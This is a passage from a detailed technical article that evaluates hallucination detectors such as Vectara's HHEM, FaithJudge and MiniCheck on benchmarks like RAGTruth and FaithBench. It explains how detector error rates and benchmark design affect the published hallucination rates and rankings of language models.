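Calibration doesn't prevent this and may contribute to it. Suppose a classifier can't tell supported summaries from unsupported ones at all. Its calibrated score for every summary is 0.77, the share that are supported, so at a threshold of 0.5 everything passes. A better classifier still starts from a base rate of 3.4 supported summaries for each unsupported one, so its calibrated score falls below 0.5 only when a summary looks at least 3.4 times as typical of the unsupported group as of the supported one. Summaries that are accurate except for small errors rarely do. Vectara doesn't state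 the threshold behind the HHEM-2.0 figures, but if it was the usual 0.5, a recall near 11% is compatible with well-calibrated scores.

The two GPT-4 rows show why comparisons with language models need caution. Vectara concludes from its tests that HHEM-2.1-Open outperforms GPT-4. In those tests GPT-4 passed nearly everything, but in Niu and colleagues' tests a later version failed most of the supported summaries. Vectara noticed that precision and recall had almost swapped and suspects that OpenAI's model updates are the cause. Its conclusion applies only to a 2023 model in one particular set-up, and on RAGTruth's question-answering part HHEM-2.1-Open's lead was only 0.17 points of balanced accuracy.

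HHEM's accuracy depends as much on the kind of text as on the version. At the same threshold, HHEM-2.1-Open caught 54% of the unsupported answers to questions but only 32% of the unsupported summaries. On AggreFact's summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, models that predate ChatGPT, the oldest version did best: HHEM-1.0 had a balanced accuracy of 78.9%, HHEM-2.1-Open 76.6% and HHEM-2.0 73%. On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-1.0 had a balanced accuracy of 53.4%, close to guessing. Its short input limit doesn't obviously explain this, because cutting off part of the source should mostly cause false fails, and nearly all its errors were false passes.

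The card's F1 of 90.47% for HHEM-1.0 on AggreFact is wrong. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and the card's precision of 67.27% and recall of 70.81% give an F1 of 69.0%.

All the HHEM figures so far come from Vectara, the company that sells it, and training data also helps explain the improvement on RAGTruth. Unlike HHEM-2.0, HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The test summaries come from the same six language models as the training summaries and follow the same labelling rules, so the test closely resembles HHEM-2.1-Open's training data. A developer whose answers come from another model should expect worse results. The fine-tuned Llama model in the table was also trained on RAGTruth and caught 112 unsupported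 summaries to HHEM's 65, but it is more than 100 times larger and wrongly failed three times as many supported ones.

### Where the scores fall

Vectara later published a less flattering account of the open model in Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison meant to show why customers should pay for HHEM-2.3. It divided RAGTruth's summaries by the length of the source and looked at the scores of the unsupported ones:

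| Unsupported summaries in RAGTruth | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, across length groups | 0.643 or higher | 0.063 or lower |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 37.7% at best | 75.8% or higher |

More than half of the unsupported summaries therefore score above the open model's cut-off. To catch half of them in every group, a developer would have to raise the threshold to at least 0.643, and the California example would still pass by 0.004. Some increase may still be worthwhile, because HHEM-2.1-Open wrongly fails only 3% of RAGTruth's supported summaries at 0.5. The gain in recall would depend on how well the scores rank supported answers above unsupported ones. *RAGognizer* (2026), an outside test, reports an average AUROC of 67.5% for the model over four question-answering datasets, so no threshold would separate supported from unsupported answers well.

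The comparison with HHEM-2.3 must include examples from RAGTruth's training set, because Vectara chose length groups with at least 1,000 samples each and the test set contains only 900 summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open had already been trained on that set, which makes its recall of 37.7% at best more disappointing. HHEM-2.3 may have seen the same examples, in which case some of its lead would come from memorization, but Vectara keeps details of its training data confidential.

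### Long sources

HHEM-2.1-Open accepts a source of any length. Its software prints a warning when the input exceeds the length T5 expects, and Vectara tells users to ignore the warning. But T5 was originally trained mostly on fairly short texts, and Vectara found that the open model's recall on the question-answering part of RAGTruth fell as sources grew longer. For sources longer than 1,536 characters (about 250 words), its scores for unsupported answers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. HHEM-2.3, which Vectara built on an unnamed model with a longer context window, did better on longer sources.

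This matters because long sources can also lead to more errors. In RAGTruth, summaries of articles in the longest third contain 0.44 unsupported passages on average, compared with 0.29 in the shortest third. Other detectors also have trouble with long sources. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which did not include HHEM, reports that all the detectors it compared lost between 0.09 and 0.23 in F1 on sources above 5,000 characters.

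Length alone doesn't predict how well HHEM will do, though. Vectara also tested both models on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries with subtler errors, such as opinions presented as facts. The specificity column is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Source | Length in characters | 2.1-Open: recall | 2.1-Open: specificity | 2.1-Open: balanced accuracy | 2.3: balanced accuracy |
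|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media interviews | Under 4,608 | 53% | 91% | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Media interviews | Over 4,608 | 33% | 92% | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Council meetings | Under 4,608 | 35% | 92% | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Council meetings | Over 4,608 | 67% | 90% | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open model did worse on longer interviews but much better on longer meetings. The median score of unsupported meeting summaries dropped from 0.82 to 0.082. Vectara calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. The unsupported summaries of long meetings may contain more obvious errors.

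HHEM-2.1-Open has similar specificity in all four groups, passing 90–92% of the supported summaries, but its recall ranges from 33% to 67%. Between a third and two-thirds of the unsupported summaries therefore get through, depending on the group. A developer who watched only for complaints about good answers being withheld would not notice this difference.

### Scoring the whole answer or its parts

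In a long answer, one wrong sentence among many right ones may barely lower HHEM's single score, much as it would barely lower an average of sentence scores. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, attribute HHEM's poor results on the summaries in HaluEval to this problem. HaluEval is a benchmark that uses unsupported texts written by ChatGPT. HHEM caught only 32.2% of the unsupported summaries and passed 79.4% of the supported ones.

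They then cut each summary into segments, retrieved the matching part of the source for each segment, and scored each pair separately. If any segment scored low, they halved the score of the whole summary. Since no score can exceed 1, a halved score can't exceed a threshold of 0.5.

| HaluEval task | Method | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole | 32.2% | 79.4% | 55.8% |
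| Summaries | Segments with retrieval | 54.4% | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Short answers | Whole | 67.2% | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| Short answers | Segments with retrieval | 54.1% | 93.3% | 73.7% |

On summaries, the new method gained 22 points of recall but lost ten points of specificity. On short answers, it gained specificity but lost recall, and overall accuracy fell. Short answers contain little to split, so the drop in accuracy probably comes from the retrieval step. Because Zhang and colleagues changed both things at once, we can't tell from their results how much of the gain on summaries came from splitting alone. The retrieval step also takes about eight hours, whereas HHEM alone finishes in ten minutes.

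Tamber and colleagues isolate the splitting better. They had a language model break each summary into claims and ran HHEM-2.1-Open on the claims, with these balanced accuracies:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (older models) | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| RAGTruth | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| TofuEval (council meetings) | 69.4% | 60.9% |

Splitting helped HHEM on only one of the three sets, RAGTruth, where the model misses two-thirds of the unsupported summaries when it reads them whole. With so many errors missed, a method that fails more summaries can catch many more of them. On the other two sets, the extra false fails probably outweighed the extra catches, which can happen with any checker that requires every claim to pass. Splitting lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on all three sets.

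A developer can try both methods on a few hundred labelled answers, but the choice also affects how much computing is needed. Tamber and colleagues split the summaries with Llama-3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many as HHEM-2.1-Open. With a splitter that large, preparing the claims takes far more computing than checking them, and HHEM loses most of its speed advantage.

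## FaithBench and FaithJudge: the classifiers tested against human labels

AggreFact and RAGTruth use summaries from older models, so researchers led by Vectara wanted a harder test that used newer models. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 articles, and found that most detectors did little better than guessing.

### How FaithBench chooses and labels its summaries

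The articles come from the set that Vectara uses to rank language models. Most are short, with a median of 184 words, and some are designed to cause errors. One puts a sentence about a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure next to a sentence about a James Taylor album of the same name. GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on Taylor's album.

To focus the annotators on difficult cases, Bao and colleagues first ran five detectors on the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two entailment models from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as LLM judges. They kept the 115 articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped articles with garbled text or too much sports jargon, which left 75.

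Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each suspect passage with one of three labels. A summary with no marks counts as consistent. The counts below are from Tamber and colleagues, who gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Clearly unsupported, and not a harmless addition | The source says someone ordered a pizza, the summary that the pizza is yummy | 396 |
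| Questionable | Readers may disagree on whether it is unsupported | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" | 67 |
| Benign | Unsupported, but common knowledge or a reasonable inference | The source gives the price of Tesla's Model S, the summary adds that Tesla makes it | 84 |
| Consistent | Nothing unsupported | | 203 |

Only 27% of the summaries are fully consistent. This low rate results from how the summaries were selected, so it doesn't measure how often these models make mistakes on ordinary articles.

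The selection also lowers the detectors' scores, partly by arithmetic. When five detectors split three to two over a summary, at most three are right. Their average accuracy on such summaries therefore can't exceed 60%, even if each detector is right 90% of the time overall. The limit is a little higher for FaithBench, because it includes all ten summaries of each chosen article and the detectors may have agreed on up to three of them. A detector that wasn't used in the selection has no such limit, and its score falls only to the extent that the same summaries are hard for it too.

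### Classifiers and LLM judges on four datasets

Tamber and colleagues ran classifiers and LLM judges on FaithBench and on the summaries from AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries. The judges worked zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained instructions but no labelled examples. The table gives balanced accuracy, measured on whole summaries in every column but the last.

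| Checker | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average | Average, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
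| Llama-3.1 as judge | 8 billion | 60.8% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.3 as judge | 70 billion | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | Undisclosed | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Specialised training can let a small classifier match or beat a much larger judge. On whole summaries, HHEM beats an 8-billion-parameter judge more than 70 times its size, and Bespoke-MiniCheck matches one with 70 billion parameters. But the best judge is almost 12 points ahead of HHEM and four ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck. All these judges are now old, and newer ones may have widened the gap.

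A judge's score also depends on its prompt. On FaithBench, GPT-4o rose from 62.5% to 65.9% when Tamber and colleagues switched to a prompt from the FACTS benchmark. When Bao and colleagues tested their own versions of the two prompts, GPT-4o fell from 56.2% with the simpler prompt to 52.2% with the FACTS one. The two teams counted borderline labels differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a difference of a few points between two judges may be due more to the prompts than to the models.

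HHEM scored 52.6% on FaithBench, 17.5 points below its average on the other three datasets. The GPT-4o judge, which like HHEM helped to select the articles, dropped 20 points. Bespoke-MiniCheck had no part in the selection and dropped 24. Helping to select the articles should lower a detector's score, but these results don't isolate that effect. Much of the drop must come from the summaries being hard for all detectors.

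Bao and colleagues broke down the errors of 13 detectors. For nine of them, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed. The MiniCheck models were stricter and failed more of the consistent summaries.

### Why splitting helps some checkers and hurts others

On average, HHEM gains 1.3 points when it checks summaries claim by claim. All of this gain comes from FaithBench, where its score rises from 52.6% to 66.7%. On the three datasets compared earlier, splitting summaries into claims hurt HHEM more than it helped. The selection panel ran HHEM on whole summaries, so the articles in FaithBench are hard for HHEM when it is used that way. They weren't chosen to be hard for it when it checks separate claims, so some of the 14-point gain is probably an artefact of the selection.

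RAGTruth shows more clearly what splitting does. Since 204 of its 900 test summaries are unsupported, the published balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to work out recall and specificity:

| Checker on RAGTruth's summaries | Whole: recall | Whole: specificity | By claim: recall | By claim: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 6% | 99% | 92% | 44% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 32% | 97% | 86% | 49% |
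| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 74% | 85% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 85% | 85% | 94% | 57% |

As expected when every claim must pass, splitting makes all four checkers much stricter. AlignScore passed almost everything when it read whole summaries, so it had 86 points of recall to gain and came out ahead despite losing 55 points of specificity. GPT-4o was already catching 85% of the unsupported summaries. It gained nine points of recall and lost 28 of specificity. (Its prompt changed too, so splitting may not be the only cause.)

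Checking these summaries claim by claim raises HHEM's balanced accuracy by only three points, but it greatly changes which summaries would pass. HHEM then rejects most of the unsupported summaries that it would otherwise pass, but it also rejects half of the supported ones.

A stricter checker can also be right to fail a summary but wrong about which sentences are unsupported. In Bao and colleagues' test, RAGAS with GPT-4o, which splits answers into claims, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. But its verdicts on individual sentences scored 50.0% against the human labels, the same as guessing. If RAGAS had not explicitly checked a sentence, the researchers counted it as a pass, which may have lowered the score.

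### FaithJudge: a judge that sees other labelled summaries

A zero-shot judge assesses a summary without seeing any examples labelled by human annotators. FaithJudge, proposed by Tamber and colleagues, gives the judge labelled examples from the same article. To assess one of an article's ten summaries, the judge receives the article and the other nine summaries, along with the passages annotators marked in them, the related source passages and the labels. If annotators had marked the false link between the two "Hourglass" titles in one summary, the judge could use that example to detect the same error in another.

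With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the same model using the better of the two zero-shot prompts. GPT-4o rose to 79.5%, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed at about 61%, so a small model may not be able to use the examples. Adding more examples mainly raised recall, while specificity fell slightly. On RAGTruth, FaithJudge raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

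The verdicts on all 750 FaithBench summaries show what a pass from FaithJudge is worth:

| Human label | FaithJudge passes | FaithJudge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

The 84.0% is the average of 322 out of 396 and 176 out of 203. Of the 329 summaries that passed, 53% were fully consistent, about twice the share before the check, and 22% contained an unwanted hallucination. These summaries are unusually hard, so a pass should be more reliable on ordinary ones.

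FaithJudge works only where people have already labelled other answers to the same source. A company whose customers ask new questions about new documents has no such labels, so it can't use FaithJudge as a pass/fail check. The method suits a fixed set of articles that many models summarise, and Vectara uses it on such a set to rank models. Some of the improvement may also come from matching the habits of particular annotators, which would not carry over to other readers.

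### Disagreement among annotators

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.679 when they added benign as a third class, and to 0.582 when they made questionable the third class and merged benign with consistent. They calculated these values after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

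RAGTruth's annotators agreed more about whole responses (91.8%), but Niu and colleagues found 78.8% agreement on the exact text they had marked. Long sources make the work harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes training 18 annotators for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with sources averaging 9,300 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six votes per sentence.

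Using a language model to label the test set is cheaper, but it can make other language models look much more accurate than they are. On TRIVIA+, a judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against labels from an LLM judge. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes, which then counted as correct verdicts. Random labelling errors lower the score instead. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same judge's F1 fell to 0.61.

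Whether a benign addition counts as unsupported depends on the definition used. Bao and colleagues count benign summaries as passes and questionable ones as failures. Tamber and colleagues exclude both from their main comparison. When they instead counted both as unsupported, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 77.6% on the articles used for their ranking.

The choice affects language models' scores too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, tying for third among the ten models. Counting questionable and benign additions as well raised its rate to 83% and put it seventh. A law firm that wants nothing beyond its documents would prefer the stricter count, but someone reading a news digest may welcome the additions.

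### What happened when people relabelled RAGTruth

When human labelers miss errors, a classifier's measured recall can be too high and its precision too low. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a classifier failed 15 of the 20 unsupported answers and eight of the 80 supported ones. Suppose a second reading finds errors in 20 of those 80, including five of the eight that the classifier failed. Its verdicts haven't changed, but its recall falls from 75% to 50% (20 of 40) and its precision rises from 65% to 87% (20 of 23).

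Relabelling also turned up more unsupported content in RAGTruth. Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, released new labels for 408 of its test responses under the name RAGTruth++. Two annotators reviewed the responses independently, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then relabelled 2,675 responses to produce RAGTruth-Enhance, the revised labels mentioned earlier. They found 1.68 times as many unsupported responses as the original annotators had.

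Many of the new annotations mark small errors. One source named the plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the response called him "John Doe". Another discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, and the response presented this tentative discussion as fact. Such changes in certainty account for 17.5% of the passages Yu and colleagues added. The tenfold increase in RAGTruth++ is probably too large to blame on careless first annotators alone, and the second group may have used a stricter standard.

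Yu and colleagues tested their own method, RT4CHART, alongside HHEM, which they accessed through Vectara's commercial service, and LettuceDetect, a small open model that marks unsupported words. RT4CHART uses a language model to split the answer into claims and check each one, first against overlapping passages of the source and then against the whole source.

| Detector | RAGTruth++: recall | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth-Enhance: recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision |
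|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 26.9% | 100% | 60.8% | 89.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 23.3% | 92.1% | 54.5% | 90.7% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 98.3% | 80.8% | 99.2% | 66.3% |

On RAGTruth++, every answer that HHEM failed was unsupported, but it caught just over a quarter of the unsupported answers. Vectara had reported a recall of at least 75.8% for HHEM-2.3 on RAGTruth's summaries, measured against the original labels. The new labels may not explain the whole gap, because Yu and colleagues don't say which version of HHEM they tested and the two sets of responses differ.

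HHEM does much better on RAGTruth-Enhance, which also includes the descriptions written from structured data. The relabelling procedure was different too. Yu and colleagues used a language model to flag responses where it disagreed with the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed only those 1,546 cases. A spot check of 70 others found the labels more than 98% accurate. But the researchers were less likely to review errors that a language model tends to overlook, which could favour RT4CHART because it also relies on a language model.

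In the last row of the table, RT4CHART with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, finds almost every labelled error, but a third of the answers it fails on RAGTruth-Enhance count as false fails. Some of these may be real errors that the reviewers also missed, so the labels limit what the test can measure. Only another review of the answers could show how many there are. Researchers still use the original labels, for instance in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026).

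### Tests outside Vectara

Several comparisons from outside Vectara include HHEM, but many come from companies whose own competing product tends to win. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them unsupported. The detector from their own company, Quotient AI, had the highest accuracy, at 82.1%. Bespoke-MiniCheck and the 8-billion-parameter version of Lynx, a Llama model that Patronus AI fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, both scored 80.8%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 74.9%.

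HHEM made different errors here than on RAGTruth. It caught 84% of the unsupported examples but passed only about two-thirds of the supported ones. The way Emery and colleagues built the examples probably explains both figures. They made many of the unsupported examples by pairing a summary with an unrelated document, which is much easier to detect than a wrong date. They also added ten irrelevant passages to the sources of the supported examples only, so a detector confused by irrelevant text would fail more of those examples.

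On long summaries of government reports, HHEM was right 91.5% of the time, while Bespoke-MiniCheck, which checks one sentence at a time, was right 50.9% of the time. Emery and colleagues found that the sentence-by-sentence detectors marked nearly every long summary as unsupported. They suggest that isolated sentences lose the context needed to understand pronouns and other references. Wrongly failing a few supported sentences in each long summary would have the same effect. On one set of short sentence pairs, Bespoke-MiniCheck did better, with 96.6% against HHEM's 67.8%.

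*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* measures how much easier artificial errors are to detect. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned separately for each dataset, had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's question answering, where ChatGPT had written wrong answers on request. On errors that models had made without being asked to, its F1 was 0.67 for RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 for TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a zero-shot judge, roughly matched the fine-tuned model on those two sets, with scores of 0.62 and 0.69.

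*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared HHEM-2.1, the 70-billion-parameter Lynx, a GPT-4o mini judge and two other methods on six RAG datasets. One of the other two, TLM, generates several answers with a language model and combines their consistency with the model's own assessment. TLM ranked in the top two on every dataset, while HHEM was never in the leading group. TLM is a product of Cleanlab, which also hosts the study's code. The study also tested whether the methods could detect incorrect answers rather than unsupported ones, which puts HHEM at a disadvantage. HHEM improved when Sardana added the user's question to the source text.

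*Hallucination Detection Comparison*, Blue Guardrails' test on pharmaceutical questions, has the most lopsided result. Six tools, including HHEM and MiniCheck, were right on 53.6% to 62.3% of the answers, while the company's own detector was right on 94.4%. The company chose the questions and sells the winning detector, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. The other tools' low scores are easier to believe because they resemble those on FaithBench.

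Detectors trained on ordinary documents may be even less reliable on answers from coding agents, which draw on code and command output. KRLabsOrg, the group behind LettuceDetect, tested how well detectors locate the unsupported parts of these answers. Existing detectors had an F1 of 0.17, and zero-shot judges with up to 550 billion parameters reached at most 0.22.

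## Vectara's leaderboard: ranking language models by failed summaries

Since 2023, Vectara has used HHEM to rank language models by the share of their summaries that it flags as containing information not in the source. By late 2025, the public ranking had covered more than 160 models. HHEM makes errors, so readers have to allow for them when estimating the true share of unsupported summaries.

### From articles to a hallucination rate

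Vectara keeps the articles private and sends each one to every model with the same instructions to use only the passage, infer nothing, add no outside knowledge and keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. HHEM then scores the summary against the article. Any score below 0.5 counts as one hallucination, whether the summary contains a small error or is mostly invented.

The prompt also supplies a sentence for the model to return if it can't summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles that the model did summarise as its "answer rate". Without the answer rate, readers couldn't tell whether a model had improved its ranking by refusing difficult articles. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate by refusing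 a few articles. For example, if a model would get eight summaries in 100 wrong but refused five of those eight articles, its hallucination rate would fall from 8% to 3 in 95, or 3.2%.

The first version of the ranking avoided this problem by comparing all models on the same articles. According to *hallucination leaderboard*, the project's original description, 831 of the 1,000 documents were summarised by every model, and Vectara calculated the rates on those alone. The drawback is that each new model can shrink the common set.

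### A larger and harder set of articles

The original articles came from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues report that half had no more than about 217 words and a quarter had no more than 42. The top models eventually had similar rates. In early 2025, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.3%, a difference of about two summaries in 1,000.

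In November 2025, Vectara replaced the collection with 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine and finance. It classes about half of them as highly complex. One example is a page from a chip's reference manual that explains how the voltages on certain pins determine the device's boot order.

Hallucination rates rose with the new collection. At launch, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were not far behind. Gemini-3-pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. A small, cheap model therefore did much better than several of the most capable models of its time. The leading companies have since replaced most of these models.

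Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles, and its results do show more failures on long and complex texts. But the prompt changed at the same time, and probably the classifier too. Tamber and colleagues report that the old ranking used HHEM-2.1-Open and the new one uses Vectara's commercial model. The commercial HHEM-2.3 detects at least twice the share of RAGTruth's unsupported summaries that the open model does, so changing the classifier could raise every rate even if the models and articles stayed the same.

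The larger collection makes the results less dependent on chance. For a rate of 3.3%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.4 with 7,731. But adding articles doesn't correct for HHEM's errors, because it makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new ones.

### What classifier errors do to the rate

HHEM fails two groups of summaries: the unsupported ones it catches and the supported ones it fails by mistake. Recall determines the size of the first group and specificity the size of the second, so

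observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and 4% of a model's summaries are actually unsupported. Out of 100 summaries, the classifier catches three of the four unsupported ones and wrongly fails an average of 4.8 of the 96 supported ones. The published rate is therefore 7.8%, most of it from false fails. For a model with a true rate of 8%, the published rate is 6 + 4.6 = 10.6%. The second model has twice the true rate of the first, but its published rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

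| Recall | Specificity | Observed, if the true rate is 4% | Observed, if the true rate is 8% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 99% | 4.0% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| 75% | 95% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 2.8 |
| 32% | 97% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 1.2 |

The last row uses HHEM-2.1-Open's error rates on RAGTruth's summaries. In every row, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 for the classifier in the worked example and 0.29 for HHEM-2.1-Open. An observed rate can be right by accident, as in the second row. At a true rate of 4%, the one unsupported summary the classifier misses almost exactly offsets the one supported summary it wrongly fails.

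Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If HHEM has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 95%, Gemini-3-pro's observed rate of 13.6% implies a true rate of 12.3%. Under the same assumptions, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's observed rate of 3.3% implies a true rate of −2.4%, which is impossible. HHEM's specificity must therefore be higher than 95% on that model's summaries. False fails are included in the observed rate, so they can't make up more than 3.3% of the model's summaries.

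The same observation does not limit how many unsupported summaries HHEM could miss. If HHEM never wrongly failed a summary but caught only half of the unsupported ones, an observed rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of 6.6%. If it caught only 26.9% of them, the recall that Yu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth++, the true rate would be 12.3%.

Error rates measured on a public benchmark are a poor substitute for the missing numbers. HHEM-2.1-Open wrongly failed 8–10% of the supported summaries in TofuEval. On the old leaderboard, it failed only about 1.3% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries in total, so it can't have wrongly failed more than that. To correct the published figures properly, Vectara would need people to label a sample of each model's summaries.

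### When the order survives

The leaderboard can rank models correctly even if its rates are wrong. If HHEM has the same recall and specificity for every model, and the two add up to more than 100%, the formula changes the rates but not their order. Under that assumption, the two Gemini models are clearly different. With a recall of 75% and any specificity compatible with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's reported rate of 3.3%, that model's true rate is at most 4.4%, while Gemini-3-pro's is at least 14.4%.

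The order can change if the classifier's error rates differ between models, and small differences are enough when two models are close. In the worked example, the better model has an observed rate of 7.8% and the worse one 10.6%. If the classifier's specificity is 92% on the better model's summaries instead of 95%, that model's observed rate rises to 10.7% and it drops to second place. If instead the classifier's recall is 40% on the worse model's summaries, that model's observed rate falls to 7.8%, the same as the better model's.

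A model's writing style can easily cause differences of this size. Longer summaries contain more claims that HHEM might misjudge, so it helps to check the average summary length that Vectara lists beside each rate. HHEM has little to misjudge when a model copies sentences from the article, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that copying the entire article would technically avoid hallucinations. A model that rephrases and generalises is more likely to be failed wrongly, as in the California example. Recall can also vary between models, because HHEM is more likely to miss subtle errors than crude ones.

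A small difference in HHEM's specificity can't explain the gap between Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Gemini-3-pro. If 3% of each model's summaries were actually unsupported and HHEM caught 75% of those, it would have to wrongly fail about 12% of Gemini-3-pro's supported summaries but only 1% of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's.

Tamber and colleagues provide a small test of how much rates and rankings depend on the checker. They had three language models generate 511 responses each and used the same three models as FaithJudge judges. The table shows the share of responses that each judge marked as failing.

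| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini-high's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| o3-mini-high | 10.2% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.9% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini-high more than triples from the most lenient judge to the strictest. Yet Llama ranks last under all three judges, and the order changes only at the top, where the leaders are two responses apart when Gemini is the judge.

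### DeepSeek-R1 and the additions that readers may welcome

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. HHEM failed 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's earlier V3, which answers directly. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports rates from pairs of LLM judges and compares two OpenAI models, o1 (which reasons first) and GPT-4o (which doesn't):

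| Checker | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 does worse than V3 with every checker, by more than ten points with HHEM and by one to one and a half points with the judges. The order of the OpenAI models differs between HHEM and the judges. The judges' results for those models differ by about five summaries in 1,000, so they don't establish that o1 is better either.

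Vectara noticed that the two DeepSeek models had similar median scores, 0.91 and 0.93, but that R1's scores were much more spread out. It suggested that R1 writes many more borderline summaries. The statistics call for some caution, because V3's published mean of 0.92 and standard deviation of 0.06 would allow less than 2.5% of its scores to fall below 0.5, not 3.9%.

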